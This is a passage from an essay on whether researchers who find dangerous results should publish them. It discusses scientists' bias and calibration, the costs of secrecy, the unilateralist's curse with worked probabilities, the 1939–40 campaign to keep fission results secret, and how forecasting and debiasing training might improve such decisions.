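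Biosecurity specialists underestimated how many of their colleagues in the life sciences had changed how they worked because of worries about misuse. In the survey, 260 people, or 15 per cent of those who answered the question, had done so, most often by talking less about their research. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, before the results came out, 59 attendees guessed how many American life scientists had made any such change. Forty-three guessed fewer than ten, and only one chose a range as high as the 260 found in the survey's sample alone.

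Scientists can know that research may be misused without considering that theirs might be. Engel-Glatter and Ienca, in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (2017), describe interviews with 19 scientists in Switzerland soon after the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. All 19 knew about the debate, whereas most scientists in earlier studies had not. Yet almost none had considered the deliberate misuse of their own work. They said that their organism was fairly harmless or didn't infect people, or that their kind of research didn't lend itself to misuse.

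Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, measured the same gap against the scientists' own standards. In 2022 they surveyed 127 researchers at one American university, asking different groups about different risks. Respondents said how often a typical scientist in their field should consider a risk, and how often they considered it themselves. For the risk that published information might help someone do harm, only 4 of 22 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff met the standard they had set for others, compared with 4 of 6 professors. Of everyone asked about this risk, 93 per cent agreed at least slightly that considering it was informally their responsibility, but only 7 per cent had received any training in it.

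These groups are tiny, and most of the respondents worked with low-risk organisms, so some had good reason not to think about misuse very often. The people who do think about it seem to be those who handle something visibly dangerous. In the Swiss project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists working with agents such as influenza virus said they discussed biosecurity regularly, while participants rated awareness elsewhere as low. That leaves out the most important case here, which is work that poses no physical danger to the researcher but could still be misused. For example, Greene and colleagues point out that a computer model of how a virus works may be useful to an attacker.

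### Do scientists overrate benefits and underrate risks?

If the holders' bias always ran one way, they could correct for it. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Cutting edge not bleeding edge*, writes that a 2013 study showed scientists overestimating the benefits of their work and playing down its risks. He gives no author, title or journal, so readers can't check the claim as it stands. Science News' *Behavioral research may overstate results* describes a paper from the same year in which Daniele Fanelli and John Ioannidis found inflated effects in American behavioural studies, which they attributed partly to loose methods and pressure to publish. But that finding concerns the size of experimental effects, not how scientists weigh benefits against dangers.

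Other evidence partly supports the claim. American nanoscientists were generally more optimistic than the public about the benefits of nanotechnology, but they worried more about some of its effects on health and the environment. So a group that automatically doubled its estimate of risk might not have underestimated the risk in the first place.

There is somewhat better evidence that researchers are too optimistic about the results themselves. Lab Online's *Optimistic cancer researchers overestimate reproducibility of preclinical studies* describes a study in which cancer researchers forecast whether other laboratories would be able to repeat well-known experiments. On average, they put the chance of again getting a statistically significant effect at 75 per cent. None of the first six repeat experiments produced one. If 75 per cent had been right for each, and the six were independent,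 the chance of six failures would have been 0.25^6, or about 1 in 4,000. The forecasts were poorly *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the events occurred.

Six experiments is a small sample, and the forecasters may have trusted the original findings too much or underestimated how hard it is for strangers to repeat a technique. If the five trust their own finding too much, they will exaggerate what it can do for anyone, including defenders. They will also exaggerate how easily an attacker could copy it from the paper if they forget how much unwritten skill it took.

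### Reasons to want a particular answer

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, observes that every reward in academic science comes through publication. Researchers, himself included, therefore start with a strong bias towards openness. A rival who publishes first takes the credit, and a doctoral student who doesn't publish may have nothing to show for four years' work. Only seven of the scientists whom Greene and colleagues asked thought that career pressures encouraged people to consider risks.

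The pressure increases as a project goes on. On a five-point scale, the scientists rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 if they did it while designing the research and 3.3 while writing up. The five already have their result, so they are deciding when holding back is hardest for them.

Money can distort estimates of benefits too. In 1980, according to *Great Expectations* in the *Wilson Quarterly*, the *New York Times* warned readers not to expect immediate miracles from interferons, which were then widely discussed as a possible cancer treatment. Researchers complained that such public doubts would make it harder for them to get funding.

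Holders can gain from secrecy and alarm too. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release protects its trade secrets and also advertises how powerful the product is. Kantrowitz says that among people who work with secrets, access to deeper ones brings higher status. Alarm can also bring in grants. American spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of the money went to civilian scientists.

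Fear of blame is probably the strongest motive for silence. If somebody misuses a published result, everyone knows who wrote it, but if people die because a treatment came two years late, hardly anyone will trace the delay to five researchers who kept quiet. Researchers can therefore fear misuse more than delay even when the delay would kill more people.

People are bad at noticing such motives in themselves. *Researchers overestimate their own honesty* (2024) describes a study by Amanda Lindkvist and colleagues in which researchers rated both themselves and their fields as better than others at following good research practice. So asking one another whether they are being objective won't help the five much. They would learn more by writing down what each of them stands to lose from publishing and from silence, and comparing that with the risk each has estimated. If the student who needs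 the paper says 3 per cent and the professor with a reputation to protect says 30, either number may be right, but both need reasons that would hold no matter who gave them.

### Two errors, in opposite directions

Supporters of publishing the H5N1 studies called them "essential for pandemic preparedness", but no one had shown that they were, though they may well have had scientific value. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* points out that people often claimed benefits for public health whether or not they had consulted anyone who worked in it. The World Health Organization held an expert consultation in February 2012, but the research was already finished, and critics said the range of expertise was too narrow. For many countries, detailed genetic study of virus samples was probably not the most practical way to prepare for a pandemic in the short term. Virologists were still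 arguing about the benefits in 2013, when the European Society for Virology defended them in a letter to the European Commission and the Foundation for Vaccine Research disputed many of them in another.

The American government made the opposite mistake with cryptography. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman tried to present the first workable public-key system, which lets people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. According to *Moths to the Flame*, an employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, warned them that they might be breaking a munitions law. The agency said the employee had acted alone. Three years later Adleman lost research funding because the agency feared his work would harm national security.

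According to Kantrowitz, the NSA objected to open research because it would show other countries how weak their codes were and might produce codes the agency couldn't break. The agency's forecast of its own losses was reasonable, but it left out nearly all the benefits to other people. Because its job was to read messages, it was badly placed to estimate the value of keeping them private. Public-key cryptography now protects payments and private messages across the internet.

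### Judging in secret

Secrecy makes all these errors harder to find, because fewer people can object. Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a meeting or in a journal, but in a secret project the critic has to persuade superiors who may have staked their careers on it. The argument then usually becomes a political one in technical language. Outsiders can't settle the argument, since they can only choose which insider to believe.

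Kantrowitz thinks secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. Once publication no longer brings rewards, people advance by pleasing those above them. Some discover that secrecy can hide waste and failure, and others copy them after seeing them get away with it. A new organisation can escape this for a while because its members bring the habits of open science with them, which is how he explains the success of secret scientific work in the Second World War. Secrecy then tends to outlast the emergency. *Secrecy versus Openness* quotes the physicist Edward Teller's remark that classification continued after the war as "our 'security,' whether it worked or failed".

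The essay offers little evidence that organisations working in secret steadily get worse, and there are counterexamples. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it, and the agency was not new by then. Defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously declining, and ordinary companies routinely develop products in private. Secret organisations can hide their failures, so their record may be worse than it looks. But these cases would fit a fixed harm from secrecy about as well as a growing one, and a fixed harm is sometimes worth accepting.

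When five people keep a secret for a few months, errors they are attached to can matter from the first day, because the people checking the result are the people who found it. Slow institutional decay hardly matters in so small a group over so short a time. In the botulinum case, withholding data delayed the tests that contradicted the original claim. Secrecy can also delay the testing of an estimate of danger. Once the group has given up publishing, its members have a reason to keep believing that the result is dangerous. Anyone they consult later will know less than they do and may defer to them.

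Kantrowitz's remedy was to run open research alongside secret programmes, on the same science but without access to the secrets. The five can do something similar on a small scale, because they can ask outsiders many of the questions they are worst at answering without revealing anything. They can ask a hospital administrator how long it takes to install an urgent software update, or someone who studies criminal gangs how often gangs adopt methods from research papers. They need to keep the questions general, because a careful listener would learn where to look from a series of specific questions about one product.

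## Allowing for the other people who could publish

Any one of the five could post the result online tonight, and so could a stranger who has found the same thing. The five have so far been estimating as if they would act as one person, but if anyone posted the result, everybody else's careful estimates would make no difference.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*: when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, because only the most optimistic of them has to favor it.

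They also give a case closer to that of the five. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

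### How the most optimistic holder decides

Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The holders don't know this value, so each makes an independent estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. Each holder publishes if their estimate is above zero.

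A single holder gets a positive estimate only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If *p* is that chance and there are *N* holders, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With five holders this comes to 58 per cent, and with twenty to 97 per cent. Nobody in the example is selfish, reckless or biased towards publishing. The average of many such estimates would be close to the truth, but the highest of five will on average be about +0.16, which is enough for that holder to publish. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

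If the five vote and follow the majority, they publish the harmful result only about 3 per cent of the time, because three of them would have to make a large mistake in the same direction. If they can't vote, each can require a higher estimate before publishing. Five independent holders should each require about +0.8 to bring the risk back to the 16 per cent for a single holder. Twenty holders would need about +1.4.

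In the example, this caution would lose little of the benefit of publishing. If the true value were +1 and each of the five required an estimate of at least +0.8 before publishing, at least one of them would still publish more than 98 per cent of the time.

### When any one person can block publication

The problem reverses when any one person can veto publication. Suppose publication is worth +1, but all five people must agree to it. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one objects is again 58 per cent, so the group suppresses a useful result more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes follow from national interest, but others may come from honest disagreement about what a resolution would do.

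| Rule for five independent holders | Publishes a harmful result (−1) | Suppresses a good result (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may publish on an estimate above about +0.8 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Many research groups unintentionally let each member both block a paper and disclose its result alone. Every author has to approve a paper before it goes to a journal, so any of them can veto the careful, reviewed version. But an author can also describe the result to a friend at a conference without anyone else's approval.

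### When the holders make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume independent errors. But the five work in the same laboratory, read the same papers and have been talking about the result for weeks, so their errors will be partly alike. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful result falls from 58 to 41 per cent, but the risk under a majority vote rises from 3 to 11 per cent and the risk under averaging from 1.3 to 10 per cent. If the errors are identical, every rule gives a risk of 16 per cent, the same as one person deciding alone.

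A shared bias is worse still. If all five overrate publication by half a unit, and their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote publishes the harmful result 17 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if any one of them may publish alone. Voting can't correct optimism that every voter shares, so the group still has to look for shared biases that come from careers or pride.

Sharing information can therefore help a lot or hardly at all. If each member knows something different and the group combines all of it, they get the 1.3 per cent in the table. If four of them adopt the opinion of a respected colleague, they are back to one person's estimate and 16 per cent. If they all come to agree with whoever is keenest to publish, they are back to 58 per cent.

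### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who act for the common good and could each publish or suppress information alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group would no longer publish or suppress too often if everyone did the same. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

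The first is to talk. People who pool their evidence and reasons may come to agree, and then nobody wants to act alone. But the five can talk only to people they know already have the knowledge, and telling anyone else would disclose it. They may also still disagree after talking, even when they all have the same facts.

A holder can also correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. Suppose she thinks publication is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, then estimates its value at +0.5. On its own, that estimate should make her 73 per cent confident that publishing is good. But if any of the other four decides to publish, the result gets out whatever she does, so her choice matters only if all four have decided against it. A holder decides against publishing 84 per cent of the time when it is harmful and 16 per cent of the time when it is good. Four refusals are therefore strong evidence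 of harm, and assuming them lowers her confidence from 73 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

That is too pessimistic if the others are also being cautious, since she learns less from a cautious person's refusal. If all five use the same cut-off and know it, the best cut-off in this example is about +1.1. Bostrom and colleagues work a similar example in which most possible values lie near zero, and get cut-offs of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. They doubt that real people can do these calculations, because people have far less computing power than the model's ideal reasoners, and the value of a real decision can seldom be placed on a neat scale. Still, a holder who finds that only she wants to publish can ask what the others might have noticed that she missed.

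The remaining way is moral deference, in which a holder keeps her opinion but lets the group decide what she does. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any agreed rule would remove the curse, even one that let the tallest person decide, though that would leave the group exposed to the tallest person's mistakes. They prefer rules that people might accept:

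- follow existing laws, institutions or customs, where these would stop people acting alone;
- hold a majority vote among those able to act, and respect the result;
- where no vote is possible, act only if you think a majority would favour it.

American microbiologists did something like this in 1974. They agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety concerns together. They worked by consensus rather than by vote, and kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, settled guidelines in February 1975. National laws are less reliable when a result can cross borders, because the country most in favour of publication is the most likely to allow it.

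Deciding who should get a vote is difficult. A vote among the people who hold the knowledge leaves out some of those most likely to object, because anyone who thought the research too dangerous to start never acquired it. Bostrom and colleagues also think there is a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, since that person would influence the others' decision without being bound by it.

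All of this depends on other people doing the same. If twenty strangers hold the harmful result and nineteen publish whenever they estimate its value as positive, the twentieth can reduce the chance of publication only from 97 to 96 per cent. The five can bind one another, but they can only guess how many strangers hold the result, using whatever they know about rediscovery. If the number is large, they will probably do more good by warning defenders than by improving their own restraint.

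### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody who defied the opinion of the time. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church.

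*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes this concession much further. Its examples of people who acted alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. People who want to act alone already face social pressure, lost funding and sometimes prison, so the essay argues that a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says that the harms there are well understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor.

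Several of these examples don't fit the curse. The curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about whether an action would achieve it, and slaveholders did not share Tubman's goal. Petrov acted alone by holding back a warning that might have led to war. The examples are also all successes, and as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people may be more likely to remember the lone actors who were right than the larger number who were wrong.

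Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, it matters why, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone corrected for that. Or humanity may have been lucky, like a gambler who wins a bad bet. Many separate successes don't rule out luck, because they may all have depended on a single bet that science would turn out well.

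If it was luck, the five should simply conform, but if it was a correction, they need to know whether their own field still defers too much. Bostrom and colleagues think science now honours originality and being first, so the old deference may have gone. That seems right about careers, but scientists also fear being blamed for misuse, which pushes them towards deference. The five know their own laboratory, so they can judge which pressure is stronger there more reliably than they could from any general argument.

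The irreversibility of publication is a better reason for restraint than the historical record. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, later astronomers could have corrected him, but nobody can withdraw a published method for causing harm. A mistaken veto may only delay publication. If each delay lasts a year and loses a fifth of the publication's value, the average loss from letting anyone veto a good publication is 0.58 × 0.2, or about 0.12, compared with 0.58 from letting anyone publish a bad one.

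But that advantage disappears if nobody ever lifts the veto, and the same people will probably vote the same way next year unless something makes them reconsider. Some delays also reduce the value by far more than a fifth. Acting on a warning about an insecure design, for example, goes from cheap to very expensive once millions of machines use the design.

Conformity can also protect people who deserve no protection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American record of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that an imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. But outsiders can't judge whether to publish a dangerous technical result without learning the secret. In an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining outsiders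 who already know the secret and asking whether they would release it to a world that doesn't. This is worth trying, though it relies on the imagination of the same people whose judgement is in doubt. A holder should at least notice if everyone voting for silence works for the company that made the flawed product.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if rivals might not, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no later stage would catch the mistake. A dangerous result can easily fall under all three. The five should therefore ask who would catch the mistake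 if they were wrong to publish. If a competent reviewer could still stop the paper, sending it to that reviewer is much safer than posting it online.

### The campaign to keep fission secret, 1939–40

In 1939 a few physicists tried to get every laboratory that mattered to hold back its results. The fullest account here is the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), based on the participants' letters and interviews.

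Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each event releases particles that set off more events. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought his idea for a chain reaction wouldn't work, and at the time they were right. They also found scientific secrecy alien.

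In January 1939, Szilard heard that uranium atoms could split, a process called *fission*. He wanted further work on it kept secret, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

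By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, the particles a chain reaction would need. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to accept the majority's wish and asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. He still thought secrecy was wrong, so his decision was an example of what Bostrom and colleagues later described as moral deference.

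It didn't bind the other holders, who were in Paris. Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot in February that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the idea had lapsed, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

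Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. His friends cabled Paris a proper plan, under which laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing them, and physicists in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought the matter was already too public, but agreed to go along.

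Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, says this was apparently because one letter had already appeared in print. Weart found more reasons. The French believed in open science and thought bombs were many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees backed. They also needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power. A misleading American news report had suggested that the important facts were already out.

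The curse explains only part of this. Joliot judged publication less dangerous than Szilard did, but he also expected others to publish if he didn't. He would have lost credit and funding by waiting. He and Fermi both believed that scientists everywhere were working on the neutron question, but according to Weart, only Paris and Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment, so the two groups could have kept the secret for a while. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

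George Pegram, who headed physics at Columbia, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too. Szilard recalled that Pegram relied partly on Rabi's report that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. That physicist had learned them from Szilard and promised to keep them secret.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany two separate letters went to the authorities. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Complete secrecy was never possible, since the prospect of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). But although the general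 idea had been in the press for weeks, these scientists went to their governments because of the French figure.

Szilard did better in 1940. In February he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, to find out whether a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind and also asked for secrecy. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published a result that pointed towards plutonium, a new material for bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, and without the government taking part, his committee controlled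 what American physicists published on the subject.

Historians disagree about what the graphite secret achieved. Weart thinks that publishing the figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured graphite themselves, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the same account and says that an error by the physicist Walther Bothe made Germany depend on supplies of heavy water from Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite was impure.

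Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that the American figure would have helped Germany much. They found from the German reports that another physicist had detected the impurities within months. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but thought purer graphite practically impossible to make. Germany was short of the raw materials, and the army wanted weapons it could use soon. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and giving graphite production the highest wartime priority. Park and colleagues also think that Fermi's encouraging figure of 1940 was almost certainly a mistake.

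Publishing that figure might still have kept German scientists interested in graphite for longer. But they would also have needed a supply of pure graphite, so keeping the figure secret probably mattered less than Weart supposed. The evidence that the French paper of April 1939 prompted official German work is stronger, because the letters to the German authorities followed it so closely.

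## Who should decide: the qualities needed and whether they can be taught

Szilard worked hardest to keep the fission results secret but shared them with a physicist in Illinois. Although Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, he held back his papers because his colleagues wanted him to. Leaving either man in sole charge would have been risky. The five researchers now have to ask what a good decider would be like, whether any of them comes close, and whether training would help.

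### What the task demands

The decision starts with estimates, so the people making it should be well calibrated. Nobody can check the calibration of someone who only says "unlikely". A well-calibrated colleague usually writes down numerical estimates with dates and scores them later.

Early estimates are often wrong, so the decider also has to be ready to revise them. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg had finished preparing an experiment that would put a virus's genes into a common gut bacterium. According to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about it and helped convince him to stop. Berg then became a leading advocate of the pause that microbiologists agreed to in 1974. Such a person can say in advance what evidence would change her mind, and changes it when that evidence arrives, even if months of work are at stake.

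Intellectual humility means knowing where one's knowledge ends. A person can have it and still be confident. A cryptographer, for example, may be quite sure that a weakness is real and still say that she has no idea what a criminal gang would do with it. People show this humility when they leave part of an estimate blank, or ask someone else to fill it in, before anyone points out that they don't know the answer.

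The group making the decision needs to know how attackers and defenders work. A person with this knowledge can describe past attacks of the same kind, and can say who would write a fix and who would have to install it. This quality is the easiest to bring in from outside, because an adviser can supply much of it without hearing the secret.

People who hold dangerous knowledge may also have to give up credit. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, made discoveries about poisons and explosives that he felt obliged "to conceal, even from my nearest Friends", so nobody could credit him with them. In a modern laboratory, a supervisor shows the same willingness when she agrees to let a rival publish first, though she shows less of it if her doctoral student is the one who loses the credit.

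The decider needs the courage to tell colleagues that their work is too dangerous, and to speak out when an employer or a government would prefer silence. Pollack had to tell a more prominent scientist that the other scientist's experiment was too dangerous. Arthur Galston, a botanist, learned that the American military had built on his work to develop Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed in Vietnam. He campaigned against it, and in 1970 he and others persuaded President Nixon to end the spraying. A person has shown courage if she has disagreed with someone who could hurt her career.

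Discretion is harder to observe, because colleagues see only the lapses. It can also conflict with courage. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send one of his earlier papers to a researcher at an aircraft company, then sent his letter of refusal to the *Atlantic Monthly*. He admitted that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, but said he wanted to raise the moral issue. His protest was brave, but by publicizing it he also told readers that an aircraft company wanted the paper.

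### Practical wisdom

Wiener could have had more courage or more discretion and still not known which of the two mattered more that week. Aristotle called the ability to judge such things in a particular case *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. He also thinks young people can be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom depends on experience of particular cases.

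Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in her employer's hospital pumps and the employer won't fix it. If a regulator can order a repair, she can tell the regulator and nobody else. If attackers are already harming patients, hospitals need to know immediately, even though a warning will reach other attackers too. If nobody has attacked a pump and nobody could repair one, saying nothing looks much better, unless hospitals could switch to another model. She needs the same qualities in each case, but the facts change how much weight each quality should get.

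Two modern defenders of practical wisdom, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe, argue that rules can't cover every case. They also think professionals who only follow rules lose the skill of judging for themselves.

But the five may struggle to recognise a practically wise person. Confident people often seem wise, and nobody can test the argument that "a wise person would see that we should publish". If practical wisdom comes from experience, it also needs the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for any intuitive skill, but decisions about dangerous results are rare and seldom bring clear feedback. Perhaps nobody has had the chance to become wise about them in general. Someone who has handled several hundred reports of software flaws may be an exception within that field, since she learned within months whether each fix worked and whether anyone attacked.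 That experience would help her much less with a decision about a virus.

### Good people or good procedures

People who would rely on individual character emphasize the moment of discovery, when only one person may know about the danger and no committee can act. The philosopher David Koepsell, in an essay in TU Delft's *Philosophical Ethics*, argues that scientists share moral responsibility for what others do with dangerous discoveries. He thinks ethical lapses usually come from a lack of reflection rather than malice, so he wants institutions to teach scientists moral principles and funders to make that education a condition of future grants.

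Yet Koepsell's history of medical research strongly supports the other side. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine by trying to infect a child, without consent or prior animal studies. He probably meant no harm, and his vaccine saved countless lives. Researchers went on mistreating human subjects even after the Nuremberg trials exposed what Nazi doctors had done. According to Koepsell, systematic prevention of such abuse began only when governments created bodies to review experiments on people.

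In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones objects to judging research by the researchers' intentions, because knowledge moves between fields and countries and nobody oversees all its uses. He would ask who can notice a risk at each stage and whether that person has the means to act. On this view, a laboratory of decent people is still unsafe if the student who spots a problem has nobody to tell.

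Anyone selecting for character would probably have chosen Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. He still regretted his part in it. In 1939 he had lacked information about the German programme and about what the Americans would do with a weapon, and a better conscience would not have given him that information. He was shocked when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

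Procedure failed in the case of the Australian mouse virus. Koepsell points out that no regulator required anyone to vet the research, and that the rules for experiments on people don't cover research that endangers only populations or ecosystems. The Australians presented their result on a conference poster as well as in a journal. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that later American proposals for overseeing dual-use biology set out the steps of an assessment but not how to weigh possible benefits against possible harms, so a committee that followed every step would still have to rely on its members' judgement.

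The five can adopt a procedure in an afternoon and check whether everyone is following it, but they can't become braver that quickly. That is a good reason to rely on procedure wherever one exists. But no procedure can start until somebody reports the result, and it may be pointless if that person has already boasted about the discovery. A laboratory therefore needs some confidence in the character of everyone likely to make a discovery, including people it would never choose to decide what to do with it.

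### What forecasting practice can teach

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran four forecasting tournaments between university teams. The Good Judgment Project won each year by a wide margin. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by project leaders Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, attributes this success to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms.

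The evidence for training is good because the project assigned people to it at random. The training took about an hour at most, and in most years it taught forecasters to start with how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates and to watch for common biases. They then chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer each year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 12 per cent lower than untrained forecasters', and they stayed ahead through tournaments of about nine months. The comparison covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions, so we can't tell from it what training does for those who lose interest.

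The scores are based on the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a 10 per cent better score means a gap only about 5 per cent smaller. For an event that didn't happen, that is like forecasting 16 per cent instead of 17. In the earlier example, the five had to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 17 per cent one, and an hour's training would not correct an error of that size. Even so, the training takes very little time for the benefit it gives.

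Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people more accurate. In most years, people who made more forecasts on each question, usually by returning to update them, did better. Tests of reasoning and numeracy also predicted accuracy fairly well, but questionnaires about perseverance and open-minded thinking did not. A laboratory therefore shouldn't choose who decides by asking people how open-minded they are.

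### What debiasing training can teach

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people either play a computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Players searched for a missing neighbour, made judgements along the way, and then learned how biased those judgements had been. One experiment covered three biases, including *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and a second covered three others.

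In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training session. The game reduced bias scores by 46 per cent immediately and by 35 per cent two months later. In the second, with 238 people, it reduced them by 32 per cent immediately and by 24 per cent after three months. The videos reduced scores by about 19 to 26 per cent immediately and 20 per cent later. About a fifth of the participants did not complete the follow-up, and neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again.

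The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise and name the biases, but in the first experiment it reduced the biases much less. People can evidently learn to spot an error without learning to avoid it, so a quiz on bias would be a poor way to choose who decides.

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether these effects carry over when nobody mentions bias. The participants were 290 business students in Paris who had signed up for the same game. In an apparently unrelated class, they decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and careful reading of the data showed that the team should withdraw. Of the students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race,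 compared with 72.2 per cent of those who hadn't.

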